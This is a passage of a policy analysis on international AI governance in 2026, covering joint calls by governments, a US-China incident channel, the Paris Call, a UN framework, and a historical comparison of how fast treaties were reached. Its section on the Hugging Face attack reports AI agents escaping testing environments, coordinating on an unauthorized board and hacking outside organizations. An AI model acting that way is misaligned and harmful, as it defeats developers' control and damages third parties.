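For now, polls show support for AI safety rules in both parties. In the Gallup poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans preferred safety rules to faster development. In a campaigners' survey of American voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026, no majority of Trump or Harris voters chose fast development with minimal regulation on any issue. But that option is extreme, and a voter who wanted modest safety tests and no treaty could also have rejected it.

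Republicans and Democrats who agree on a general principle may also disagree about a specific treaty. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers would give Republican senators a much stronger reason to object than the pandemic agreement did. Supporters could reduce this risk by recruiting Republicans before a text becomes public, as Kennedy did with senators of both parties for the test ban. Bannon and Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which was a start, but neither is a senator.

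Alarm can also encourage governments to race. If people believe that superintelligence will decide which country dominates the world, they may want their own country to build it first. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Beijing already sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Shortly before Amodei signed the employees' statement, Anthropic warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States and called for a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Both concerns may be justified, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that Anthropic wanted China to slow down and the United States to stay ahead.

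The best answer to this suspicion is to emphasize dangers that would threaten both countries, whichever is ahead. Neither government gains if an AI system escapes its developers' control or if one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, also wrote that the two countries need to discuss how to prevent existential risks and keep humans in control. American campaigners would be more persuasive in Beijing if Chinese scientists made the case with them, and in Washington if they could show that the limits they want would bind China equally.

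## What governments agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments published two joint calls on advanced AI, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The UN secretary-general asked for a common framework within a year. None of these steps was legally binding. Governments took up several ideas that experts had prepared, mostly the less demanding ones, and left out limits on AI development.

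### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. More disclosures followed, including of attacks by Anthropic's models. On September 23, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

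These incidents did far less damage than Chernobyl, but they were actual losses of control over AI, which until then had only been forecast. The victims included organizations that had no part in the tests.

Leaders talked about AI more than they had in earlier years. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September, up from five statements four years earlier. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, later counted 135 leaders who had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

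It is unclear how much of this rise the attack caused, because hundreds of millions of people had started using AI chatbots in the meantime. A count for September 2025 would be a better baseline. The figures also don't distinguish leaders who feared losing control of AI from those who feared their countries would not get enough of it.

### Twenty states call for control

On September 21, about ten weeks after the attack, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short statement on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 states, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey. By November 20, the list had grown to 32 states.

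The leaders wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

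The Call has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds or compulsory tests. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, although many of the signatories could have proposed laws requiring tests. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Without the United States and China, the Call covers very few of the companies that build the most advanced models.

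Campaigners wanted much more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI companies and make executives criminally liable for significant harm. He also wanted countries to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself, and to ban companies from selling in their markets unless they met basic safety requirements.

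AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to seeking a global agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the European Union and the United States could instead enforce existing laws now, including laws against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

Spielkamp is probably right about the time, but enforcement in Brussels and Washington would give most other countries no say and no guarantee of hearing about an incident. Governments can also pursue both enforcement and an international institution. The European signatories could have acted on most of Aguirre's list without such an institution, but they announced nothing similar, which is a reason to doubt how much they would accept in a treaty.

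### The Security Council and Singapore's idea

In New York on September 22, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the members.

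Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite of the American one. But China had not signed the Call two days earlier, and its speech supporting global governance committed it to very little. Both countries can veto Council decisions, so the Council could not have imposed rules on either of them.

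On September 26, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closer to asking for a treaty when he told the UN General Assembly that governments must explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026). This is more tentative than the article's headline, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. His speech did not table a draft or begin a negotiation.

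The safeguards Balakrishnan wanted included rigorous testing by companies before they deploy AI, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He suggested that an international institution might be necessary to set technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. He thought it was too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

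A framework convention suits that view because it can leave the limits for later. President Erdogan of Turkey similarly called for a common international legal framework, so at least two governments had raised the possibility of a treaty.

### A channel with Beijing and an accord with companies

Trump and Xi Jinping ended a three-day summit in Washington that same week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

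The two governments did not say which incidents they would report or what a report would contain. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel gives officials a way to talk without requiring them to disclose anything. It would be useful if an AI system built in one country attacked the other and the attack looked like a deliberate operation. But it would not help third countries. Under a purely bilateral arrangement, neither government would have to tell Australia that an American company's agent had entered an Australian database.

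Trump also set limits on cooperation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. Verifying any limit on AI would require some opening up, so his position rules out verified limits of any kind as well as a slowdown.

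On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and only American. It could still help a later international agreement, because companies that have already admitted auditors give up less by accepting international ones. But the American government could also cite it to argue that new rules are unnecessary.

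### The Paris Call

On November 9, after talks at the G7 summit in Évian in June, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris, with some taking part remotely. The resulting declaration is the most detailed of the joint texts and the only one that companies signed alongside several governments.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at the launch. Ten companies joined them, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Britain and Japan were not among the first signatories either, although their prime ministers attended, as did Bessent. By November 23, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

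The commitments, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes them, differ for companies and governments.

- Developers will publicly disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks. They will let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight.
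- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They also plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
- Governments, developers and researchers will develop a common framework for evaluations, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository.
- All the signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

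The evaluations can build on an existing network of government AI institutes, so nobody has to set up an agency first. OpenAI's signature matters more than that of a country with no advanced AI industry, because OpenAI can shut down its agents and report what they did.

But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling in a market. If the European Union adopted this rule, it would make the principles enforceable, although the United States would probably treat it as a trade barrier. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could oversee models in different ways, which suggests that even friendly governments were not ready for a single system.

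### An unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The difference matters because, if a person only has to approve the start of an operation, drones could choose every target after that. Udinmwen observed that the two governments would still have to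 decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi's reported words don't mention military operations. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) calls Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on nuclear weapons the first such statement by China. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than that agreement, but what either leader accepted in Shenzhen is much less clear.

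Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, agreed that commanders needed clear limits on which decisions they could leave to machines. He also complained that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war. Experts could prepare these without waiting for another summit. The joint definition of "meaningful human control" that Tianjiao Jiang had proposed in September would have made the Shenzhen understanding much easier to write down.

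The meeting did not reduce competition over technology. Three days earlier, on November 16, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent insisted that human control over military operations had nothing to do with that competition. He may be right that the two governments can keep the issues separate, as the superpowers did when they agreed on the hotline. A limit on AI training would be much harder to separate from the competition, because it would restrict what both sides are competing to build.

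### A framework within a year

Barbados and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23. The organizers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda. They expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures and testing approaches, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country apply the rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework within a year. He also wanted countries to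 learn about near misses as well as serious incidents, which would go beyond the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

Gill said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. That makes a one-year deadline more realistic. The main weakness is that Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet a deadline they did not set.

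The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, concentrates on investment in poorer countries. Participants wanted governments, companies and foundations to provide a basic level of computing power through regional pools of AI chips. This investment matters for safety because many countries cannot test a model or respond to an AI attack. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

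Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted buyers to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. Rich countries learned in the pandemic talks that poor countries will not accept duties without getting something in return. Preparing an offer now on computing power, testing and compensation could prevent a similar dispute over AI.

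### The text ready for Miami

In early September, ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles" on AI at a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. G20 leaders are supposed to adopt the principles formally later in the year, and are due to meet at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami on December 14 and 15. The principles encourage countries to write separate rules for each sector, avoid creating new regulators, and work more closely with companies when evaluating technology, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

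China and Russia supported the principles. InfoCom reports that all 20 members did, but this is doubtful because the United States had excluded South Africa from every meeting of its G20 presidency, as Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists the summit's three main subjects as AI innovation, deregulation and energy.

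So the AI text most ready for leaders to adopt in December discouraged new regulators. Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the European Union belong to the G20, and their leaders also signed the Call for an international institution within three weeks of the Chapel Hill meeting. The two positions are just about compatible if the institution only sets standards and convenes meetings, but governments that support both have not yet made a difficult choice.

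Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the ministers to regulate practical and real harm instead of hypothetical risks. The Hugging Face attack was a real harm, so even by his standard there is a case for reporting incidents and testing agents before companies release them. The American government had temporarily stopped two Anthropic models in June on safety grounds, so it evidently accepts that some models need oversight but wants to decide alone when to intervene.

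### Which prepared ideas governments used

The comparison below sets the statements of 2026 beside drafts and expert texts that already existed.

| Idea | Earlier version | What governments did with it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | A treaty requiring audits of powerful models (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Both Calls ask for it, and companies accepted it voluntarily in Paris |
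| Incident reports | The 1986 accident convention | Both Calls support them, and the United States and China agreed on a channel |
| An international agency | An agency that inspects suspected sites (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | The first Call asks states to "explore" an institution, without mentioning inspections |
| Framework convention | Outline by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024 | Singapore raised the idea |
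| Thresholds | Caps on computing operations in three draft treaties | States would meet when AI crossed a capability threshold, which they have yet to define |
| Shutdown | People must be able to halt AI that improves itself (Rome Declaration) | Companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their own models |
| Limits on training, chips and research | MIRI's agreement, 2025 | Not in either Call |

Governments thus adopted procedures but left out caps and prohibitions. The threshold is the clearest example. The draft treaties require a developer that reaches the cap to stop, whereas under the Call, governments would meet. A meeting has some value because it could lead to a decision, but the developer could continue in the meantime.

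Some of the wording also seems to resemble earlier proposals. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed prohibitions that would "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks", according to its website, *red lines*. The leaders who signed the 2026 Call wanted to "build on existing international mechanisms", but they left out enforcement, the red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls for developers to be liable for their models and for countries to share AI's benefits. Liability reappears in the Paris Call, and the leaders' Call includes fairer access to AI.

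Shared wording is evidence of influence but does not prove it. Diplomats use phrases like "build on existing mechanisms" on almost every subject, and a government can come to support independent testing without reading an open letter. Governments had also used some of this language first, so campaigners may have borrowed it from officials. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the United States and China both supported, described particular risks at the "frontier" of AI and problems of control.

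Støre gave better evidence when he told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from AI companies' representatives. The Call also cites warnings from leading scientists and executives. Elite opinion therefore seems to have affected when the governments acted, or at least how they justified it. There is much less evidence that it affected how far they went, since many of those scientists and executives had asked for ways to slow AI down.

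No complete draft treaty seems to have helped directly, because the leaders in September wanted something on testing and incident reports. A short model text on AI incidents would have suited them better. The 20 states could have proposed it at once, but their companies would have had few incidents to report, and it would have needed American participation to be really useful.

### Is anyone moving toward a treaty?

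A hopeful observer could argue that governments are using the policy window step by step. More states joined both Calls within weeks, the texts became more specific between September and November, and Britain plans to make AI a leading subject of its 2027 G20 presidency. The Center on International Cooperation suggests the coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's wider talks might eventually converge. The ozone agreements also began with a convention that set no limits.

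The comparison with ozone is loose, however, because the 1985 convention came with a date for the next stage. In 2026 the states behind the two Calls promised to explore and study new arrangements, and the only deadline for a framework came from an official about to leave his job. These steps could lead to a negotiation, but so far no group of governments has given anyone a mandate to write an agreement.

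The great powers may also prefer to deal with each other. Trump and Xi reached understandings twice in two months, while neither of their governments signed the joint Calls. A bilateral deal would be easier to negotiate and would cover most of the leading companies. But this preference looks stronger in Washington than in Beijing, which at least argued for a larger international role at the Security Council. The two leaders also left the Shenzhen understanding unwritten, although they would have had good reason to write it down if they wanted to rely on bilateral agreements.

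The most pessimistic interpretation is that no government that matters wants a treaty, and for the United States this fits the evidence best. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said people had to watch the technology carefully. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set seems to include incident channels and voluntary audits, but not an international body with power over American companies. Some American politicians disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but she does not speak for the administration.

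The evidence on whether the 32 states behind the first Call would support a treaty is weaker. Their request to explore an institution that verifies what companies do makes little sense if they oppose every treaty, because such an institution would need some agreement between governments. But they may also have signed because exploring an institution commits them to nothing. Asking them to propose a text on incident reports, with a date for the first meeting, would be a better test. Britain could include that in its G20 program, and the states that signed the Calls could start without waiting for the United States.

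## When preparation speeds agreement: the cases compared

Twenty states published their call on frontier AI about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Governments took twice as long to agree on the nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl, but those were binding, unlike the call. The comparison below therefore shows what each agreement left out as well as how quickly it was reached. The months are approximate and counted from the triggering event or, where no single event started the talks, from the starting point named.

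| Agreement | Trigger or starting point | Text ready at that time | States able to block | Decision rule | Months to adoption / entry into force | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 on terrorism | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Adopted treaty with four parties | None objected | Security Council vote | Under 1 / under 1 | Definition of terrorism |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Expert guidelines | Willing, if weapons were exempt | Consensus | 5 / 6 and 10 | Duty to report weapons accidents |
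| Hotline | Missile crisis, October 1962 | General proposals | Both willing | Two governments agree | 8 / in use after 10 | Any duty to use it |
| Partial test ban | Missile crisis, October 1962 | Tabled draft | Soviet Union, willing by July 1963 | Three governments agree | 9 / 11 | Underground tests |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | Preliminary Austrian draft | None; opponents stayed out | Two thirds, if consensus failed | 11 / 29 | The largest military powers |
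| Health regulations, 2005 | SARS alert, March 2003 | Proposals for most main ideas | None | WHO majority | 26 / 51 | Sample sharing |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | Two rival drafts | European Community, willing by 1987 | Large producers had to join | 28 / 44 | A complete end to CFCs, added later |
| Health regulations, amended 2024 | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Regulations of 2005 | None | WHO majority | 52 / 68 | Duties on drug companies |
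| Chemical Weapons Convention | Halabja, March 1988 | Rolling text with many brackets | United States and Soviet Union, both willing by 1991 | Consensus | 54 / 109 | The reserve stock the United States had wanted |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | None | None alone | WHO two-thirds majority | 64 / not yet open for signature | Rules on sharing pathogens and benefits |
| Baruch Plan | Atomic bombings, August 1945 | None; American plan seven months later | Soviet Union refused | Great powers had to agree | No agreement | |
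| Autonomous weapons | Talks from 2014 | None; rolling text later | United States and Russia refused a treaty | Consensus | No treaty after 12 years | A mandate to negotiate one |
| Advanced AI | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Model texts | United States refused international rules | Each government signs for itself | 2, for a non-binding call | Limits on development |

Good drafting did not make up for a refusal by a government whose consent was necessary in any of these cases. The Baruch Plan and the rolling text on autonomous weapons were both detailed, but neither led to a treaty. By contrast, Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline quickly with only general proposals to start from.

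### The fastest route: resolution 1373

On September 28, 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures when it finds a threat to peace, so no government had to sign or ratify anything.

When the UN Security Council drafted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* after the September 11 attacks, it could borrow wording from an existing treaty. France had proposed a treaty against the financing of terrorism in the fall of 1998, and the General Assembly had adopted it in December 1999. Only four states were parties at the time of the attacks, according to *Taking Stock* (Musmeci, 2023), a legal study of Council resolutions that work like legislation. The IMF handbook chapter *The Sources of International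 Norms and Standards* describes the resolution's paragraph criminalizing such financing as "very close" to the treaty's language. The resolution also calls on states to join the treaty as soon as possible. The treaty had 80 parties by April 2003 and later reached 188.

The Council went further than the treaty, which covers money intended for terrorist acts. The resolution also forbids people to provide funds or financial services to anyone who commits such acts, whatever the money is for. But the Council did not adopt the treaty's definition of a terrorist act, which is roughly violence meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. Each state could therefore decide whom the new duties covered.

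That omission probably helped the Council finish so quickly. India had circulated a draft of a comprehensive treaty on terrorism in 1996, according to a report by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, AALCO (2004). A UN working group negotiated it from October 15 to 26, 2001, when governments were intensely focused on terrorism, and agreed on most of the articles. Delegates came "tantalizingly close" to finishing, according to the UN's *Final Agreement Elusive, Legal Committee Endorses Further Work*, but could not settle the last few articles. As of 2026, governments still had no agreed binding definition of terrorism, according to *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* by GICJ, a Geneva human rights group. If the Council had insisted on one, it might have been deadlocked too.

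The quick agreement left terrorism undefined, which harmed other people. Just Security's *An Undefined Defining Moment* lists governments, including those of Egypt, Turkey, China and El Salvador, that used the missing definition to justify repressive laws against political opponents, human rights defenders and journalists. Global Observatory's *Human Rights and Counterterrorism* (2021) also attributes systematic misuse of counterterrorism law to the missing definition. Some of these governments would have persecuted their critics anyway, but the resolution gave them an international duty to cite.

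The other main criticism is that the Council bypassed the consent states normally give before a treaty binds them. The United States prepared the text and the Council held no open debate beforehand, so most governments had no opportunity to object. Musmeci argues that the Charter lets the Council respond to particular situations but not write general rules of unlimited duration. Defenders of the resolution reply that the Charter's list of non-military measures only gives examples, and that making a treaty takes too long when a threat is urgent.

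In 2004 the Council used the same method in resolution 1540, which orders states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. This time governments could comment before the vote. India, Pakistan, Indonesia and Iran objected to the Council acting as a legislature, and Nepal complained of a treaty made "by its fiat". Switzerland accepted the method only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. Governments were much more welcoming when, from 2014 onward, the Council imposed duties concerning foreign terrorist fighters, so their objections seem to depend partly on the subject.

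The point about duration is harder to answer than the point about urgency. An emergency can justify skipping a negotiation, but not making the rules permanent. In a report shortly before the resolution's tenth anniversary, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism recommended replacing it with a resolution outside Chapter VII, because he did not think that chapter was a proper basis for permanent duties of this kind. The Council could have met much of this criticism in 2001 by giving the duties an end date and asking the General Assembly to negotiate a replacement. The Council can also impose such duties only when none of its five permanent members objects, which currently rules out binding limits on AI.

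### One trigger, two speeds

Four of the triggers each led to a quick agreement and to other talks that dragged on or failed. Talks that followed the same trigger responded to a shock of the same size, so comparing them is fairer than comparing talks that followed Chernobyl with talks that followed SARS.

After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council and the negotiators of the comprehensive terrorism treaty both had complete texts. Only the Council succeeded, because its fifteen members could bind all UN member states and avoided defining terrorism. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two Western test-ban drafts of August 1962 were equally ready, but only the one without inspections became a treaty.

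After Chernobyl, governments agreed on reporting and assistance much sooner than on liability, even though liability already had two treaties and reporting and assistance had only expert guidelines. COVID-19 best fits the idea that preparation speeds agreement, because governments amended the existing health regulations sooner than they finished a treaty with no earlier text. But the treaty also required much more of them.

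In all four comparisons, the quick and slow talks differed in cost or in the number of governments that had to agree, so the readiness of the text alone does not separate them. This is evidence against treating a ready text as the main cause of speed. A ready text may still save some months for governments that are already close to agreeing.

### How much a few months are worth

A few months can matter a great deal if a policy window closes quickly. The following model is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast these windows close. Suppose that the chance a window is still open halves every six months. If talks take *t* months and the chance that every needed state would accept the text is *a*, the chance of agreement in time is

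*P* = *a* × 2^(−*t*/6)

Suppose first that every needed state is willing, so that *a* is 1. Talks take 18 months, with six spent writing a text and twelve bargaining over it, and have a 12.5 percent chance of finishing in time. A ready draft that saves five of the six months of writing raises this chance to about 22 percent. If preparation also halves the bargaining time, the talks take seven months and the chance rises to about 45 percent. If one needed state refuses, *a* is zero, and the chance of agreement is zero regardless of preparation.

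The benefit of preparation depends on how quickly the opportunity for agreement passes. As a very rough guide, the share of Americans who told pollsters that COVID-19 was a top priority halved about every 15 months.

| Window halves every | No preparation (18 months) | Ready draft (13 months) | Ready draft and half the bargaining (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 22% | 45% |
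| 15 months | 44% | 55% | 72% |

In every row, shortening the bargaining adds more than having the draft, because it saves six months instead of five. The difference could be larger in practice, since work that shortens bargaining often also makes states more willing to agree. If the chance that the window is still open halves every six months, doubling the chance that a reluctant government accepts raises the odds of agreement as much as saving six months does. Raising that government's chance of accepting from 30 to 60 percent may be easier than shortening a negotiation by six months, or much harder, depending on why the government is reluctant.

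The model underestimates the chance that long talks will succeed. It would put the Pandemic Agreement's chance of adoption after 64 months below one in a thousand, but WHO's members adopted it. Attention can return, and a negotiating body with a mandate and a deadline can continue after the public has lost interest. This supports using the first months of a window to get a mandate, even if the treaty will take years.

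### What made quick agreement possible

Acceptance by the states that matter is the only condition that holds in every case, but which states matter varies greatly between, say, landmines and CFCs. Preparation helps most when it shows early which terms these states could accept, as the accident guidelines and the Western test-ban draft of 1962 did. Unofficial talks can probably reveal which of two terms a government prefers, but they are less likely to reveal the least it would accept, which it has reason to hide.

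A fallback often saved an agreement when the preferred terms failed, as with the partial test ban and the voluntary clause on weapons accidents. A fallback is worth having if it does some good by itself or, like the ozone convention of 1985, commits governments to a further step. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty accepted "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", but this compromise did very little good by itself and did very little to commit governments to a further step.

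Most of the quickest agreements, such as the partial test ban and the accident conventions, needed little negotiation over verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has by far the most demanding inspections of the treaties compared, took eight years of work on its rolling text. For AI, this favors starting with an agreement on reporting incidents rather than one on limiting training.

The forum mattered less than the talks on autonomous weapons suggest. Governments finished the accident conventions by consensus in five months, while the Pandemic Agreement went slowly even though they could outvote a holdout. A voting rule helps mainly when the objectors are few and the agreement can work without them, as at the Oslo conference on landmines.

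After acceptance, a low burden on states is the factor most consistently associated with fast agreement. Resolution 1373 is a partial exception. It required states to pass new laws and supervise banks, but the governments that had to do most of this work had no vote. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can agree even when compliance would be expensive, if someone reduces the cost first. Work on substitutes for CFCs may have helped that treaty more than another year of drafting would have. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, so the equivalent might be compensation, shared access to safe systems, or assurance that rivals will stop too.

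### Research on the length of negotiations

Most statistical research on how long negotiations take concerns trade agreements. These differ from treaties on dangerous technology because trade negotiators mostly exchange concessions on market access and can try again later if talks fail. The results still provide some evidence about what slows bargaining.

The regional trade talks that VoxEU describes took longer when more countries took part, especially if those countries came from different regions. The same article reports that the first round of world trade talks, in 1947, involved 19 members and took eight months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, ended with 125 members and took 91 months. The later round also covered far more subjects, so the number of members explains only part of the difference. Experts from 62 countries settled the nuclear accident conventions in less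 than four weeks, which suggests that a large group can work quickly when its members have few concessions to trade.

Ambitious terms also slow negotiations. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016), a draft paper on 198 trade negotiations since 1990, compared each agreement with those its members had already signed. Democracies usually finished sooner than autocracies, but their leaders became reluctant once an agreement required them to go beyond their earlier treaties on 19 percent or more of the provisions. Services, investment, intellectual property and product standards were particularly difficult. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also links longer negotiations to deeper agreements and domestic political constraints. Both results fit Putnam's account of domestic approval.

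Lechner and Wüthrich also measured something close to preparation, which is whether two countries had signed similar treaties in the past. Such countries already share much of a text that both found acceptable. In the 2016 draft, similar past treaties made talks more likely to begin but did not shorten them. Their later revision found that differences between past treaties did lengthen talks. The revised result supports using wording that governments have already accepted elsewhere, but it deserves some caution because it changed between versions of the study.

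The effect of a first draft may depend on who writes it. Simonelli (2011) studied 168 agreements in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*. When an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, but talks on other subjects were shorter. Governments may write the first proposals themselves on the security subjects they care about and leave the difficult or unpopular ones to an organization. If so, the organization's draft did not cause the delay. The result is still a reason not to assume that a method that worked for ozone will work for weapons.

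The most practical finding is that agreements without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. It comes from *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015), which used a random sample of agreements on different subjects. The likely reason is that governments bargain harder over terms they may have to live with indefinitely.

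If an end date halved the bargaining time in the illustrative model, the talks would take 12 months and have a 25 percent chance of finishing in time, compared with 22 percent for a ready draft. Adding the date takes only one sentence. But governments may choose short-term agreements for subjects that are already easy to agree on, so the real effect is probably smaller. They would also have to agree again when the term ended, and for a treaty on AI, much more could be at stake by then.

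### Drafts that nobody remembers

Histories of successful treaties usually mention an early draft, while drafts that came to nothing mostly sit in archives, so it is easy to overestimate how often preparation works. A fair estimate has to count the proposals that failed as well. Suppose that ten of twelve quick agreements had a prepared text, but that 50 proposals in all had one and ten did not. The success rate would then be 20 percent in both groups (ten of 50 and two of ten), and the comparison would show no benefit from drafting.

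Some failed negotiations do leave records. In the working paper *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) counted the trade negotiations that the United States and Canada had opened since 1980 and found that 46 percent had failed. She treated talks as failed if the governments had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next 12. The failed talks took at least 161 years in total, or about five years each on average, while the median time to negotiate an agreement in her data was 18 months. A few extremely long failures may account for part of this gap.

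In Konken's explanation, trade talks seem to have a limited time in which to succeed. They often lost momentum when a new leader had other priorities, and countries found failure easier to tolerate once they had many trade agreements. Outside events also ended some talks. For example, Canada's negotiations with Thailand ended after a military coup.

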